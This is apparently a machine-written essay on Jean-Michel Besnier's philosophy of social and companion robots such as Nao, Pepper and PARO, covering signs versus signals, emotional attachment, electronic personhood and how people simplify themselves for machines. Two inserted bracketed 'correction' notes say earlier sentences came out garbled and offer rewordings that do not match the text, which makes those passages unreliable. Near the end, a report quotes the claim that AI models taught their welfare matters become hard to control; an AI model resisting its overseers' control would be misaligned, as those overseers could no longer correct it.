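# Jean-Michel Besnier on social robots and emotional attachment to machines

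## Who Besnier is and where his thinking about robots starts

Jean-Michel Besnier (born 1950) is a French philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at Sorbonne University in Paris. Since the late 2000s he has written about the machines that people let into their homes, hospitals and schools. He thinks how people change by living with robots matters more than what robots will be able to do, which is the subject of most arguments about them. These changes include how people speak and what they take a human being to be. In an interview by Labroux-Satabin (2017) for the French weekly *La Vie*, he worries that people may agree to narrow their own humanity as artificial intelligence enters every part of life.

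He finds this worry even in warnings that were probably about something else. Speaking to DirectIndustry e-magazine in *Artificial intelligence transhumanism post humanity between fear and imagination*, he took Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk's public warnings about AI killing the human race to mean that people might dehumanise themselves, though Hawking, at least, meant his more literally.

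### Career and writings

Besnier trained in philosophy and took a doctorate in political science. According to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Jean-Michel Besnier*, he taught from 1988 to 2001 at the University of Technology of Compiègne, an engineering school north of Paris, and headed its department of technology and human sciences for three years. At the Sorbonne he held a chair in the philosophy of information and communication technologies. From 1989 he also belonged to CREA, a laboratory of the École polytechnique and the national research agency CNRS that worked on cognitive science, according to a biographical note in his *Des identités en question* (2008). From July 2009 to April 2011 he was scientific director for science and society at the French research ministry. He therefore worked for decades alongside the engineers and cognitive scientists whose descriptions of the mind he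 criticizes.

Besnier sets out his thinking on robots in four main texts. The earliest is *Demain les posthumains* ("Tomorrow the posthumans"), about whether humans will give way to beings they create, part machine and part organism. Bibliographies usually cite the Fayard edition, Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* (2010), and Besnier himself gives that year. But the Université de Lille's reading list *Le transhumanisme* (2020) includes a 2009 edition from Hachette Littératures, so the book came out a year earlier than usually stated.

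*L'Homme simplifié* ("Simplified man") followed in 2012. Its subtitle, "the star-key syndrome", refers to the way automated telephone menus make callers behave like machines to get served. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* ("Do robots make love?", 2016), Besnier and the surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre debate transhumanism through twelve questions. Transhumanism is a movement that seeks to use science and technology to raise human physical and mental capacities past their present limits. Its aims include defeating ageing and even death. Alexandre mostly welcomes this prospect, while Besnier mostly does not.

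The text closest to the subject is also the shortest, an eight-page chapter called "Le robot, alibi d'une humanité fatiguée d'elle-même" ("The robot, alibi of a humanity tired of itself"), which opens Parizeau and Kash's collection *La société robotisée* (2019). In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, a later lecture at the Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank, Besnier (2023) states more plainly some distinctions that he only touches on in the chapter.

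### Robots built for company

Besnier notes in his chapter for Parizeau and Kash that in everyday French, almost any machine that has some mobility and seems autonomous is called a robot, including vacuum cleaners, drones and even search engines. He is troubled by a much smaller group, social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or displayed emotion. A companion robot is a social robot meant to keep someone company or help care for them.

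One of Besnier's examples is Nao, a walking humanoid robot a little under 60 centimetres tall, made by the French company Aldebaran. It could talk, recognise faces and spoken phrases, and dance. Its creator, Bruno Maisonnier, had run a bank's Polish subsidiary before he changed careers in 2005, according to CESA's *La robotique, le futur fleuron du savoir-faire technologique français* (2014). Aldebaran sold Nao around the world, and universities studied it. In *Formes de présence avec les robots humanoïdes ?*, the semiotician Tsala Effa (2013) used dances by Nao and Honda's Asimo to ask in what sense a robot can be "present" to a person, for instance by standing beside or facing them.

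Pepper, which Aldebaran built for the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, was larger and moved on wheels. In Robohub's interview *On Pepper, Aldebaran and emotional robotics* (2014), Maisonnier gave its price as about 2,000 dollars and described how it was supposed to work. An "emotional engine" combined facial expression, tone of voice, gesture and small noises such as laughter into a single higher-level message. It sent this message to the dialogue software, and another program chose movements and sounds to go with the reply. This is artificial empathy, in which a machine detects a human emotion and displays a fitting response, whether or not it feels anything. Maisonnier's account is a designer's pitch from before Pepper went on sale to consumers, so it is better evidence of the company's aims than of how well the robot recognised emotions.

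PARO, a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, does much less. It has white fur and sensors for touch, sound and light. When someone strokes it or speaks to it, it moves its head and flippers and makes seal-like cries. It cannot walk or talk. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. The collection that includes Besnier's chapter also has one by the philosopher Monique Lanoix on how PARO affects the work of carers. *In the company of robots* (Bensoussan, Constantinides and colleagues, 2016) described companion robots as already in use in retirement homes and schools, and as the objects of a very powerful attachment.

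Besnier reports that roboticists give robots a human shape for a practical reason: evolution fitted the human body to human surroundings, so a machine that has to work there needs a head, arms and legs too. He finds this answer disappointing, adding, "Too bad for poetry." Some engineers may have told him this, but Maisonnier's reasons were different. He told Robohub that people have evolved to interact with humanoid shapes, and that Pepper had no legs because people rarely use their legs to socialise. He wanted a friend and companion for the home, and said industrial robotics did not interest him. His account supports Besnier's case better than Besnier's own does, because it means that people's attachment to the robots was a design goal at Aldebaran, not a side effect of making them fit human surroundings.

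### The tool and the word

All of this rests on a view about how humans became human. Besnier takes from palaeoanthropology, the study of early humans and their remains, the idea that speech and tools evolved together, each driving the other. In the book with Alexandre, he says that technology and language allow our species to have a history, then repeats the phrase to stress the "and". He starts from Rousseau's definition of the human being as perfectible. On this view, an animal is at birth more or less what it will be when it dies, whereas humans are born unfinished and have to develop the rest themselves. Tools help them do this, which is why Besnier calls technology *humanogène*, a maker of humans. Language also helps, since it lets people argue about what the tools are for.

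Besnier says that this holds for our species "alone", which is open to doubt. The neurobiologist Georges Chapouthier has a chapter in Parizeau and Kash that treats animals as beings of culture, with a section on their language, morality and aesthetics. But Besnier's argument doesn't need the word "alone", because it requires only that humans depend on both halves of the pair.

[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Besnier's argument survives without the word, though, because all it requires is that humans depend on both halves of the pair."]

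He illustrates the point with a myth from Plato's *Protagoras*. The titan Epimetheus gives claws, fur and speed to the animals and forgets to keep anything for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and technical skill from the gods for them. In Besnier's retelling, people with only these gifts would not have survived, because rivalry and selfishness would have made their society unlivable. Zeus foresees this and sends Hermes with one more gift, the art of politics. Besnier describes this art as language for arguing, deliberating and deciding what to do with what technology makes possible.

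Besnier's gloss is loose. In Plato's text, humans work out speech and names early on, with the technical skill they already have, and Hermes brings a sense of shame and of justice. So the myth does not set language against technology as neatly as he does. Besnier also leaves out that Zeus orders Hermes to give the political art to everyone, unlike medicine, which only a few need to master. This detail would have helped him, because it is a good argument against leaving decisions about technology to engineers.

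Besnier thinks that modern societies have kept Prometheus's gift and neglected the one from Zeus. He quotes a maxim to Alexandre that he attributes to the physicist Dennis Gabor: anything technically feasible deserves to be done, whatever the ethical consequences. He grants that ethics committees examine new techniques, but says they face politicians and industrialists for whom innovation has become dogma. Alexandre replies that people will go further because they can, which is roughly the attitude Besnier is attacking.

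Even if speech and tools together made us human over hundreds of thousands of years, it does not follow that a few decades of lopsided progress can undo that. Besnier has to explain how technology could damage language, and he does so through the difference between signs and signals.

### The symbolic, signs and signals

Besnier fears the loss of "the symbolic", his word for the human activity of making and debating meaning through language, ritual and culture, which serves no single practical end. At a funeral, for example, the speeches and black clothes do nothing to speed up the practical task of disposing of the body. In the 2019 chapter he defines the symbolic function only as going beyond a strictly practical purpose. In the 2023 lecture he adds that symbols bind people to one another and feed the dialogue each person has with themselves. He also links symbols to the ability to resist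 automatic reactions and to do things that are of no use, such as writing poetry.

In Besnier's vocabulary, a sign has to be interpreted and can be ambiguous or false, while a signal only triggers a behavioural reaction. He says in the lecture that a sign calls for dialogue and further signs.

Suppose a caller hears "for billing, press 2" and presses 2. The system connects the call to billing. The caller may have pressed the wrong key, but can't press 2 ironically, and the system's response doesn't depend on the caller's reasons. After forty minutes on hold, the caller tells a friend, "Wonderful service." The friend knows this is false. To understand it, she has to compare the words with the situation and guess the caller's mood. She can then joke back, sympathise, or miss the point and ask what the caller meant, and no single reply is the correct one. The difference lies in how people use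 an expression, since a caller who says "two" aloud to a voice menu is using a word only as a signal.

Besnier follows the critic George Steiner in thinking that humanity began when people discovered they could say what is not, and so did not have to accept reality as the only norm. Lies depend on that ability, but so do fiction and political hope. In the lecture, he contrasts this view with that of the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, who has experimented with implanted chips and hopes for direct communication between brains. By Besnier's account, Warwick regards language as a source of endless disagreement and deceit, and would gladly be rid of it. Besnier describes language in much the same way but does not consider its looseness a fault.

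Pepper is an awkward test for the distinction between signs and signals. Maisonnier's favourite example was a person who says yes but means no, and he wanted the robot to notice. The software he described would reduce the mismatch to one message, "she means no", and use it to trigger a reply. So although noticing the mismatch sounds like interpreting a sign, the robot would be turning an ambiguity into a signal, which seems to me to be what Besnier objects to.

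Chatbots are a harder case for Besnier's distinction between signs and signals. In 2023 he said that people are led to believe conversational agents use signs when they only produce signals. But a chatbot can answer irony with irony, and that is an exchange of signs by the outward test that a sign calls for another sign. Besnier can maintain his claim only by adding that a sign needs someone with an inner life to mean it. This is consistent with his tying symbols to inner life, but then nothing a machine says or does could count as evidence against him.

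### Neither technophobe nor neutral

Besnier does not consider himself hostile to technology, though readers could easily get that impression from all this. After telling the Prometheus story in Alexandre and Besnier, he says his position cannot place him among the "obtuse technophobes". He calls himself a modern, someone who still thinks tomorrow could and should be better than yesterday, and says a liking for technology comes naturally to such people. He dismisses the Luddites and the Amish ideal, which he calls folklore. When Alexandre brings up retinal implants and gene therapy for blindness, Besnier agrees at once that nobody should go without them, but asks whether people must therefore accept everything else they are able to do.

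In a joint prologue, the two authors write that they still disagree fundamentally but share a belief in reasoned discussion. Both are also convinced that technology is not good or bad in itself, and that everything depends on how people choose to use it.

That last statement fits Besnier less well than it fits Alexandre. Someone who believes that tools helped to make humans can hardly think of them as inert until a user decides what to do with them. Two of Besnier's remarks also leave little to the user's choice. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's review *Humain trop inhumain*, he claims in *L'Homme simplifié* that technology is gradually emptying language of its complexity and inner depth, and in the 2023 lecture he calls digital culture as such "desymbolising".

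The positions are compatible if technology has no fixed moral value but still changes the people who use it. On that reading, everything depends on how people choose to use their machines, but they make that choice by talking it over, and Besnier thinks the machines are weakening conversation.

[Correction: in the paragraph on Pepper as a test for the distinction, "which seems to me a fair description" should read "which is a fair description".]

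## When a robot stops being a tool: companionship, emotions and personhood

Besnier doesn't think every machine does this, and some robots please him. In his chapter for Parizeau and Kash he welcomes exoskeletons that help soldiers move in combat and bedridden patients move around a hospital. He is also glad of robots that enter a reactor core, search a disaster zone or assemble cars. Robots that keep people company are another matter. He scatters his reasons over the chapter, but put in order they come to this:

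1. A tool extends what people can do, and a robot that does only that is welcome.
2. Some services have a symbolic side as well as a practical one. A robot that seems to provide such a service is no longer just a tool, and people call it a companion.
3. A tool helps a person, whereas a companion seems able to take a person's place.
4. A companion calls for dialogue, and people who live with it change, as dog owners do.
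5. Scientists and engineers already describe consciousness and emotion so thinly that a machine could have them.
6. People can therefore treat a robot as a social partner, and even as something that law and morality should consider, without believing that it is conscious.
7. Once they do, it is not unreasonable for them to accept that robots will replace humans.

When Besnier writes that accepting replacement is "not unreasonable", he is describing what follows from a view of the robot that he rejects. Out of context, the conclusion could be mistaken for an endorsement.

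### Wards and nursery schools

Besnier says that if machines ran a palliative care unit, a psychiatric ward or a nursery school, it would herald a world in which humanity had become superfluous, however empathetic the machines were.

Palliative care is the best of the three. The doctors have stopped trying to cure the patient, so much of what remains is talk, company and pain relief. Lejeune's 2017 review, *Laurent Alexandre et Jean-Michel Besnier. Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, reports Besnier's ironic remark that patients can't expect much humanity from high-tech medicine until they reach palliative care. Robots would then be taking over the one part of the hospital where he still finds some humanity.

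Besnier is more speculative about nursery schools. He says that South Korea is preparing to equip its nursery schools with robot teachers, which will deliver knowledge without hesitation or any possibility of reply. He wonders how children raised by efficient, neutral machines will cope with the chaotic and capricious world of adults. He offers no evidence about such children, who would presumably still experience that world at home.

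Robots on car assembly lines replaced people too, so replacement alone can't separate a companion from a tool. Besnier needs to say that it matters what the robot takes over, and his idea of the symbolic allows him to do so. A car door is the same whoever welded it, but a visit to a dying patient is valuable partly because somebody chose to come, and that value is missing when a machine performs the same gestures.

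Even so, Besnier describes institutions run entirely by machines, while care homes that use PARO have one robot among human staff. He would need a further premise to get from one robot to a ward without people, perhaps about managers cutting costs. He only hints at this premise when he complains of a "productivist and competitive" society.

The comparison with dogs also supports Besnier's argument less than he wants. He mentions Clifford Simak's novel *City*, in which dogs outlive humanity, and says that a dog makes its owner take walks and even speak in a certain way. A robot that talks would change its owner more. But people have kept dogs for thousands of years without dogs taking over. A companion can therefore change people without replacing them, so his argument has to rest on what is special about robots, which is that people may credit them with minds like their own.

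### How feeling shrinks to a signal

Besnier blames this on behaviourism, the school of psychology that describes mental life as responses to stimuli, without reference to inner experience. He is struck by how computer scientists talk about the consciousness they might one day give a machine. They describe only a rule by which the machine monitors itself and improves through trial and error.

Besnier finds the same spirit in *Walden Two*, a novel by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner about a community organised on behaviourist principles. He says that speculation about robots is subtler but also aims to manage relations between people by treating each person as a black box that receives stimuli and produces responses. A robot is ideal for this because it has no inner life to interfere.

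He then turns to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Besnier draws from this the view that being intelligent is nothing more than behaving suitably in a difficult situation. He adds the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's denial that there is a "ghost in the machine", and says that cognitive scientists claim to have solved the mind–body problem in a similar way. Applied to emotion, this view implies that feeling something is only emitting signals, which a robot can decode and imitate. If that were true, nothing would be missing from artificial empathy of the kind Maisonnier planned for Pepper.

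Besnier reports this view without endorsing it. He calls it a crude materialism and says it benefits posthumanists, because fusing with a machine is less shocking if the soul is an illusion. He himself claims that people's relation to a robot is never more than an exchange of signals, however elaborate.

Besnier lumps together people who disagreed. Cognitive science developed largely in revolt against behaviourism and brought inner representations back into psychology. Turing's test was about intelligence and did not extend to emotion. Turing also considered the objection that a machine must really feel before anyone can say it thinks. He replied that people, too, can judge one another only by what they say and do. Besnier needs to answer this argument, but he doesn't do so in the chapter.

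Besnier's picture of the roboticists is partly right. In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) distinguish an "internal" approach, which tries to build models of human or animal emotional systems into robots, from an "external" one, which produces only the expressions of emotion. Besnier's description fits only the external approach. But Damiano and Dumouchel also say that existing social robots such as PARO reproduce little or nothing of the mechanisms behind emotion as it is usually understood.

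### Emotion as something between two parties

The philosophers Damiano and Dumouchel ask whether robots can coordinate affectively with humans, and they answer yes. They think "Can robots have emotions?" is the wrong question because it assumes that an emotion is a private event inside an individual.

When two people meet, each one's face, posture and tone of voice partly determine how the other is disposed to act, which in turn alters the other's expression. This happens mostly without their awareness, and it comes before any cooperation or conflict because it settles whether they want to do anything together. On this account, an emotion is a moment in the process that stands out, for instance because an attitude has become stable or has suddenly reversed. The expression therefore comes before the emotion and causes it. Damiano and Dumouchel compare sadness to being taller, which John can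 only be in relation to someone else.

This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the robot. The robot takes part if its displays and the person's keep adjusting to each other and change what the person is disposed to do. Damiano and Dumouchel grant that current robots do this narrowly and rigidly, and less richly than animals do. They still consider the relationship authentic, and of a new kind.

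Besnier could call this behaviourism applied to a pair, since it also leaves out inner experience. That would be a little unfair, because coordination belongs to the pair and neither party controls it. A better objection is that Damiano and Dumouchel define coordination as reciprocal, but say that the exchange changes the dispositions of the human users and only "sometimes" those of the robots, depending on the machine. When a woman strokes PARO, her attitude to it may change a good deal, but it is much less clear what attitude PARO has to her.

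They also admit that their use of "emotion" no longer matches the everyday meaning, and they consider this clash with common sense a strength. It may be one for designing experiments. But Besnier's objection still holds, at least for palliative care, because a dying patient may want to know whether anybody in the room minds that she is dying, and she can't learn that from a theory of coordination.

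Damiano and Dumouchel's ethical criticism mostly does not apply to Besnier, because it is aimed at writers such as the American sociologist Sherry Turkle, who would keep social robots out of human relationships altogether. Damiano and Dumouchel reply that condemning all social robots rules out useful ones, such as those that help children with special needs to practise social skills, and leaves engineers without guidance. They propose "synthetic ethics", which involves examining each robot's effects case by case and working with the people who build it.

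Besnier would dislike a robot-run nursery school even if no child were deceived into thinking that the teacher had feelings, because he worries about what the children would become. Since this concern is about effects, he has good reason to want the case-by-case work. The CNRS Ethics Committee's *The Phenomenon of Attachment to "Social" Robots* (2024) also stops short of condemning the technology. It calls on researchers to be vigilant about attachment and considers how public research can contribute responsibly to developing such robots.

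### Robots that resemble people

Besnier takes some of his evidence about empathy from Japan. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how people respond to increasingly humanlike robots. People warm to them up to a point, then recoil when the likeness is close but not perfect, a dip known as the "uncanny valley". In their interview *Le bouddha dans le robot*, Zaven Paré, Emmanuel Grimaud and Chihiro Minato call Mori the "grandfather" of most Japanese robots, including Asimo, which one of his students developed.

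Besnier says Mori demonstrates that empathy with robots can be disturbing, but Mori only conjectured this. The conjecture is also awkward for Besnier, because if people recoil from machines that almost pass for human, those machines are poor candidates to replace anyone. PARO looks like a seal, so it falls well outside the uncanny valley.

He also quotes Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds androids that closely resemble people, as saying that our relationship with them mainly reveals how humans relate to one another. Besnier says this was the main theme of *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about a society living with androids that was received with some amazement in France. He finds it strange that people forget they are only exchanging signals with the robot, then expect this to help them understand what they could be to each other.

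But Ishiguro's remark doesn't depend on robots being anything like people. A man who screams at a robot shows something about himself even if the robot feels nothing. Besnier reasons the same way when he treats society's enthusiasm for robots as a clue to the spirit of the age.

In the last chapter of Parizeau and Kash, the philosopher Catherine Larrère traces the problem to resemblance. People build robots to take over unwanted tasks, so they make the robots as much like themselves as possible, and then fear that the robots will replace them. She calls robots *imposteurs par destination*, impostors by design. The pattern goes back at least to Descartes, who imagined a machine that nobody could tell from an animal. She says this pattern also devalues people, because a person who can be replaced by a thing seems worth no more than that thing.

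Besnier could agree with all of that. But if the imposture comes from design, designers can make robots differently. Larrère's example is the "cobot", a word coined in 1996 by two Americans working for the car industry to describe machines that collaborate with people. A cobot is valuable when it does something useful that its human partner can't necessarily do, so it isn't a rival. Larrère takes up Grimaud's question of why a good relationship with a machine should have to begin by confusing it with a human being.

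The example of factory cobots doesn't rebut Besnier, who would readily class them as tools. To rebut him, Larrère would need a companion robot that people value as a robot, and cobots can't show whether one could exist. She concludes that we should study people's relation to robots and give robots a chance.

### Love, sex and mortality

Alexandre and Besnier take their title from the question of whether robots make love, but that is only one of the questions they debate. According to Lejeune, Besnier fears that sexuality would be reduced from a desire to a need, and that people could deprogram the need if they saw a reason to. He also holds that love and death are linked, so that if death disappeared, love eventually would too. Lejeune says Alexandre would like to make humans immortal and seems to deny that death has the symbolic meaning Besnier finds in it.

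Lejeune finds Besnier clearly the more convincing philosopher and often continues the argument in his own voice. Lejeune, not Besnier, writes that desire would abolish itself without the limits set by death and other people, and that lovemaking would shrink to robotised masturbation before vanishing.

The contrast between desire and need applies to robots. Any food can satisfy hunger, but to desire someone is to want that particular person, who may say no. In Gènéthique's *Robots at the age of transhumanism*, an interviewer quotes the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, who expects robots always to agree with their users and never to make them feel ashamed. A lover like that would meet a need but could not be desired in this sense. A manufacturer could build a robot that sometimes refuses, but Besnier would then have to say that its refusals are only signals, which brings back Turing's question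 of how anyone can tell them from real ones.

The link between love and death is a weaker argument here because it isn't about robots. A widower who falls in love with a companion robot is still mortal. The argument works better against Alexandre's hope of immortality, but not very well even there, because people who no longer aged could still die in accidents and lose one another, and the immortals of Greek myth often fall in love. To use it against robots, Besnier would have to add that both lovers must be able to die.

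Damiano and Dumouchel raise a nastier case, sex robots with a built-in "rape option". They argue that if relations with robots are merely fake, then so is the violence, and people who condemn robots as fakes have no grounds for objecting to it. Besnier can still object because he cares about what happens to the user. Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, describes a similar argument by the American researcher Kate Darling, who borrows Kant's reasoning about animals to propose legal limits on how we treat lifelike robots, so that people don't get used to behaving immorally. Her proposal would not require giving robots rights.

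### Electronic persons and moral status

Besnier reports that, in posthumanist utopias, the robot is an invitation to widen the concept of "humanity", perhaps to clones, cyborgs and animals as well, and that this larger humanity would need its own system of values. He finds the proposal revealing but doesn't support it. In Alexandre and Besnier, Alexandre gives him the example of Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who is among the theologians who want intelligent machines to be able to receive baptism if they ask for it.

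The case for including animals on this list differs from the case for including robots. As Larrère points out, the usual argument for giving animals moral consideration is that they can feel, and people can accept it without calling animals human. Whether robots can feel is disputed.

Lawyers had a more practical reason for considering robot personhood. Corval quotes Maisonnier, Pepper's creator, who argued that a learning robot's behaviour would come from its factory settings, its own experience and what it learned from other robots, so probably nobody would be morally responsible for it. In its resolution *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017), passed by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long term, responsible for making good any damage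 they caused. According to an interview the Parliament published about the resolution (European Parliament, 2017), the text covers care robots, among other machines.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter calling the idea of legal status for robots "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", Euronews (2018) reported. In the letter, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories argued that giving robots the legal status of human beings would grant them rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights. They also rejected the legal status of a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it. They denied that liability for robots would be impossible to prove, and said the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. According to Corval, the measure was never adopted.

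Besnier doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the proposal. The closest he comes in his 2019 chapter is to remark that a robot need not be conscious for people to think that law and morality apply to it. His criticism of behaviourism wouldn't apply to an electronic person of this kind, which is a device for paying compensation and implies nothing about feelings. He would have more reason to worry about the word "person" if it encouraged people to see an insurance arrangement as a partner.

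By late 2026 the argument had moved on to AI models without bodies. On 8 October Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its Claude models, to apply only in extreme cases. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so it adopted a moral rule without first settling whether they are conscious, much as Besnier had described. Business Standard reported that month that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In December TechSpot reported that he had since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

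## How people adapt themselves to machines, and why they accept it

Besnier fears that robots will replace people in the future, but he thinks people have already started adapting themselves to machines. He calls this change simplification. People reduce their gestures, speech and idea of themselves to what a machine can handle. On this view, a robot can stay fairly stupid and still take over a good deal of human life, because people will have simplified themselves to suit it.

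### From the dog to the robot

In his 2019 chapter, Besnier says nobody doubts that animals helped to domesticate humans. Dog owners, for example, behave with their dogs in a way that is elementary compared with what conversation between people demands. Besnier thinks constant contact with robots could have the same effect on our gestures, our language and our way of seeing the world. He also speculates that neuroscientists may one day find reduced brain plasticity in people who have given up other humans for machines.

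The comparison shows that a companion changes its owner, but not that the owner loses anything. A man who says "sit" and "good girl" to his dog can still argue about pensions in full sentences an hour later. Parents also switch between baby talk and ordinary speech. People change how they speak all day, and speaking simply doesn't usually make them lose the other ways.

Owners also say many things to dogs that aren't commands, such as apologising to them or asking what they think of the weather. The dog doesn't understand and nothing practical comes of it, so by Besnier's own definition this talk is closer to the symbolic than to a signal. The comparison with dogs supports his argument only for people who have hardly anyone else to talk to. For everyone else, he needs an example of a machine that people didn't choose and can't easily avoid.

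### The star key

Besnier gives the example of the telephone menu in *L'Homme simplifié*, the source of his term "star-key syndrome". As Le Quotidien du Médecin describes it, the caller hears a quarter of an hour of Vivaldi before an inhuman voice orders them to say certain words or press the star key.

Suppose a woman wants to close her late father's telephone account. The company has shut its local office, so she has no choice but to deal with a machine. A recording offers her billing, faults or new contracts. None of these covers her father's death, so she has to decide which is closest. When she says, "Well, it's about my father," the recording replies that it did not understand, so she says only "billing". Next time she will say "billing" straight away, because she has adapted her speech to a system that has not changed.

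Besnier emphasizes the start of this sequence most. He told Labroux-Satabin that using an instrument is optional, and that alienation begins when people lose the initiative, so that they respond to abstract orders and nobody treats them as intelligent beings. He says a neurobiologist would explain that interacting with a machine activates the same areas of the brain as carrying out automatic actions. This is plausible for someone pressing 1, then 3, then star on a phone menu, but it can't be true of machines in general, since people write novels on computers.

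Companies and governments were simplifying people long before they had computers, though. A bereaved daughter filling in a paper form also has to tick the closest box when none fits. But a clerk used to be able to listen to her story and write a note in the margin. Much of what Besnier dislikes about the telephone menu comes from a manager's decision to do without the clerk.

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the book extends the diagnosis to administrative software, biometric scanners and text messages, where simplification has done away with syntax and spelling. Text messages are a bad example because the reader is another person, and a message without punctuation or tone of voice, such as a bare "ok", often takes more interpreting than a letter.

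Besnier also thinks that machines have simplified what people mean by intelligence. In Descartes's time, he told Labroux-Satabin, it meant having knowledge and ideas, but with artificial intelligence it has come to mean performing operations. He prefers the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that there are several intelligences, including a musical one. In Alexandre and Besnier, Alexandre predicts that countries that select embryos for IQ will soon dominate the others. Besnier answers that this fetish for IQ belongs to another age, and that measuring humans this way turns them into animals or machines. But computers can't have started this kind of measurement, because Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence test in 1905.

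His example from work is "functional stupidity", a term he takes from business sociologists. He told DirectIndustry e-magazine in 2019 that companies encourage employees to react rather than think or use what they know. He said even graduates of Harvard or HEC, a leading French business school, find that employers in finance want them to be responsive rather than inventive. "We're becoming basic," he said. But Mats Alvesson and André Spicer, who introduced the term in 2012, mainly blame managers who discourage staff from asking for reasons, and their theory hardly depends on machines.

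### Newspeak, lies and memory

In the chapter, Besnier asks how anyone would get a robot to do what they want without speaking its language. He compares that language to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, from which the ruling Party removes words until nobody can express a disloyal thought. He says robots already require people to speak it. He cites Steiner's idea that humanity began with the ability to say what is not true, and concludes that a language without ambiguity or lies would mean the death of humanity.

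The vocabulary of Orwell's Newspeak does shrink, but the Party also uses Newspeak to lie, as when it calls a forced-labour camp a "joycamp". Newspeak is therefore a poor example for someone who fears a language without lies.

People also lie to telephone menus. A caller who has heard that the sales queue is shorter presses the key for new customers, even though she isn't one. The menu limits what she can say, but it doesn't keep her from lying. The other half of the prediction has since proved wrong too, because chatbots produce ambiguous sentences and fluent falsehoods every day.

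Besnier has two worries about memory that seem to conflict. In the chapter he says that robots with unlimited memory will take us away from culture, which needs people to forget things and to distort their memories as they talk to one another. But he told Labroux-Satabin that machines weaken our memory by doing the remembering for us. He can hold both views if he values the way people rework their memories. A family that retells the story of a wedding changes it each time, and the changes reflect what the family now thinks of the bride. A complete video removes both the need to remember the wedding and the freedom to change the story. Families have had wedding videos for decades, though, and they still tell stories, often while watching them.

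### Tired of being human

The woman with the telephone account puts up with the menu because she has to. But Besnier thinks people also welcome their dependence on machines, which Le Quotidien du Médecin calls "voluntary servitude", a phrase from the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie. Besnier's explanation, given in the title of his chapter, is that humanity is tired of itself and the robot is its alibi.

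Besnier takes part of this from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 described "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at being inferior to the machines they made. Anders's example was a friend who hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of machinery, as if they were too clumsy to be seen. In the 2023 lecture Besnier adds a related complaint from Anders, the "malaise of singularity", which is that a person can't be replaced with an identical copy the way a broken factory product can. Anders told of a dying man who asked whether he could be kept like tinned fruit, or whether someone could find a spare man for him.

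The robot then becomes an ideal, because engineers build it with rigour, whereas people are born by chance. It isn't fragile, and Besnier notes that books and films often show it as serene as a Buddha, with neither freedom nor passion. He quotes the novelist Jean-Michel Truong's view that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima nobody could want the future to have a human face. Besnier sides with the writer Roger Caillois, who found human dignity in the unfinished state that the robot's admirers want to escape, because that state leaves people free to make themselves.

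In the undated essay *Individu et platitude*, Besnier objects to the popular image of the internet as a planetary brain with each user as a neuron, since a brain can lose one neuron with little effect. He cites the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom immorality begins when people say that someone else can take my place, because I then have no reason to feel responsible for anything. Besnier writes that humans are becoming superfluous and, worst of all, that they put up with it. Anders helps explain why they might. Being replaceable ought to alarm people, but someone ashamed of being fragile and unique could welcome it.

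Besnier's evidence for this thesis is thin. He says many speeches by transhumanists would support it, but transhumanists are a small and unusual group who can't speak for humanity. The woman on the telephone is tired of hearing Vivaldi, not of being human. In his interviews, the closest that ordinary people come to Promethean shame is at a congress of radiologists. He told MedicalExpo e-magazine, in *How to Safeguard Humanity in a Context of Excessive Automation?* (2022), that the radiologists were all convinced young people should stay out of the profession because machines read scans so much better. But that sounds more like worry about jobs than shame.

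The sociologist Alain Ehrenberg's *La Fatigue d'être soi* ("The weariness of being oneself", 1998), which Besnier cites in the lecture, offers a better explanation. Ehrenberg argued that depression had replaced guilt as the typical disorder of the age because society now expects individuals to take the initiative all the time. Besnier treats this weariness as closely related to Anders's shame, although Ehrenberg's argument has little to do with feeling inferior to machines. People worn out by decisions might well find it restful to follow a machine's instructions on which key to press, even if they have never heard of transhumanism and don't admire robots.

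### When a change is a loss

Besnier himself says that every culture transforms the people who share it, and so do tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus complains that writing will make people forgetful, and Besnier told Labroux-Satabin something similar about computers. Thamus may have been right, but few people would give up writing to remember better. Besnier therefore has to explain why adapting to machines is worse than adapting to writing.

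Besnier's idea that tools and language made us human together implies that a change is a loss if it leaves people less able to discuss the tool or refuse it. This is a better test than whether the tool simplifies communication, since traffic lights reduce communication to three colours and nobody is worse off. Writing easily passes the test, since Plato used it to criticise writing, but a telephone menu fails because it gives callers no way to object to the menu.

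By this test, Besnier still has much to prove. The woman has lost something if she can't reach the company in any other way, but she would get it back if a law made companies answer the telephone. The loss would be deeper if she carried the habit into the rest of her life, and spoke to her friends or thought about her father in the categories of the menu. Nothing in the telephone example makes that likely, and only studies of how people speak and behave could settle whether it happens.

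### Neutral tools and "hegemonic" technology

In their joint 2016 prologue, Besnier and Alexandre said that everything depends on how people use technology. In January 2017 Besnier told Labroux-Satabin that the trouble with all technology is that it "wants to be hegemonic". Two years later he told DirectIndustry e-magazine that technology has an "endogenous logic" by which everything feasible gets done, and that innovators would keep improving AI even if everyone declared it harmful.

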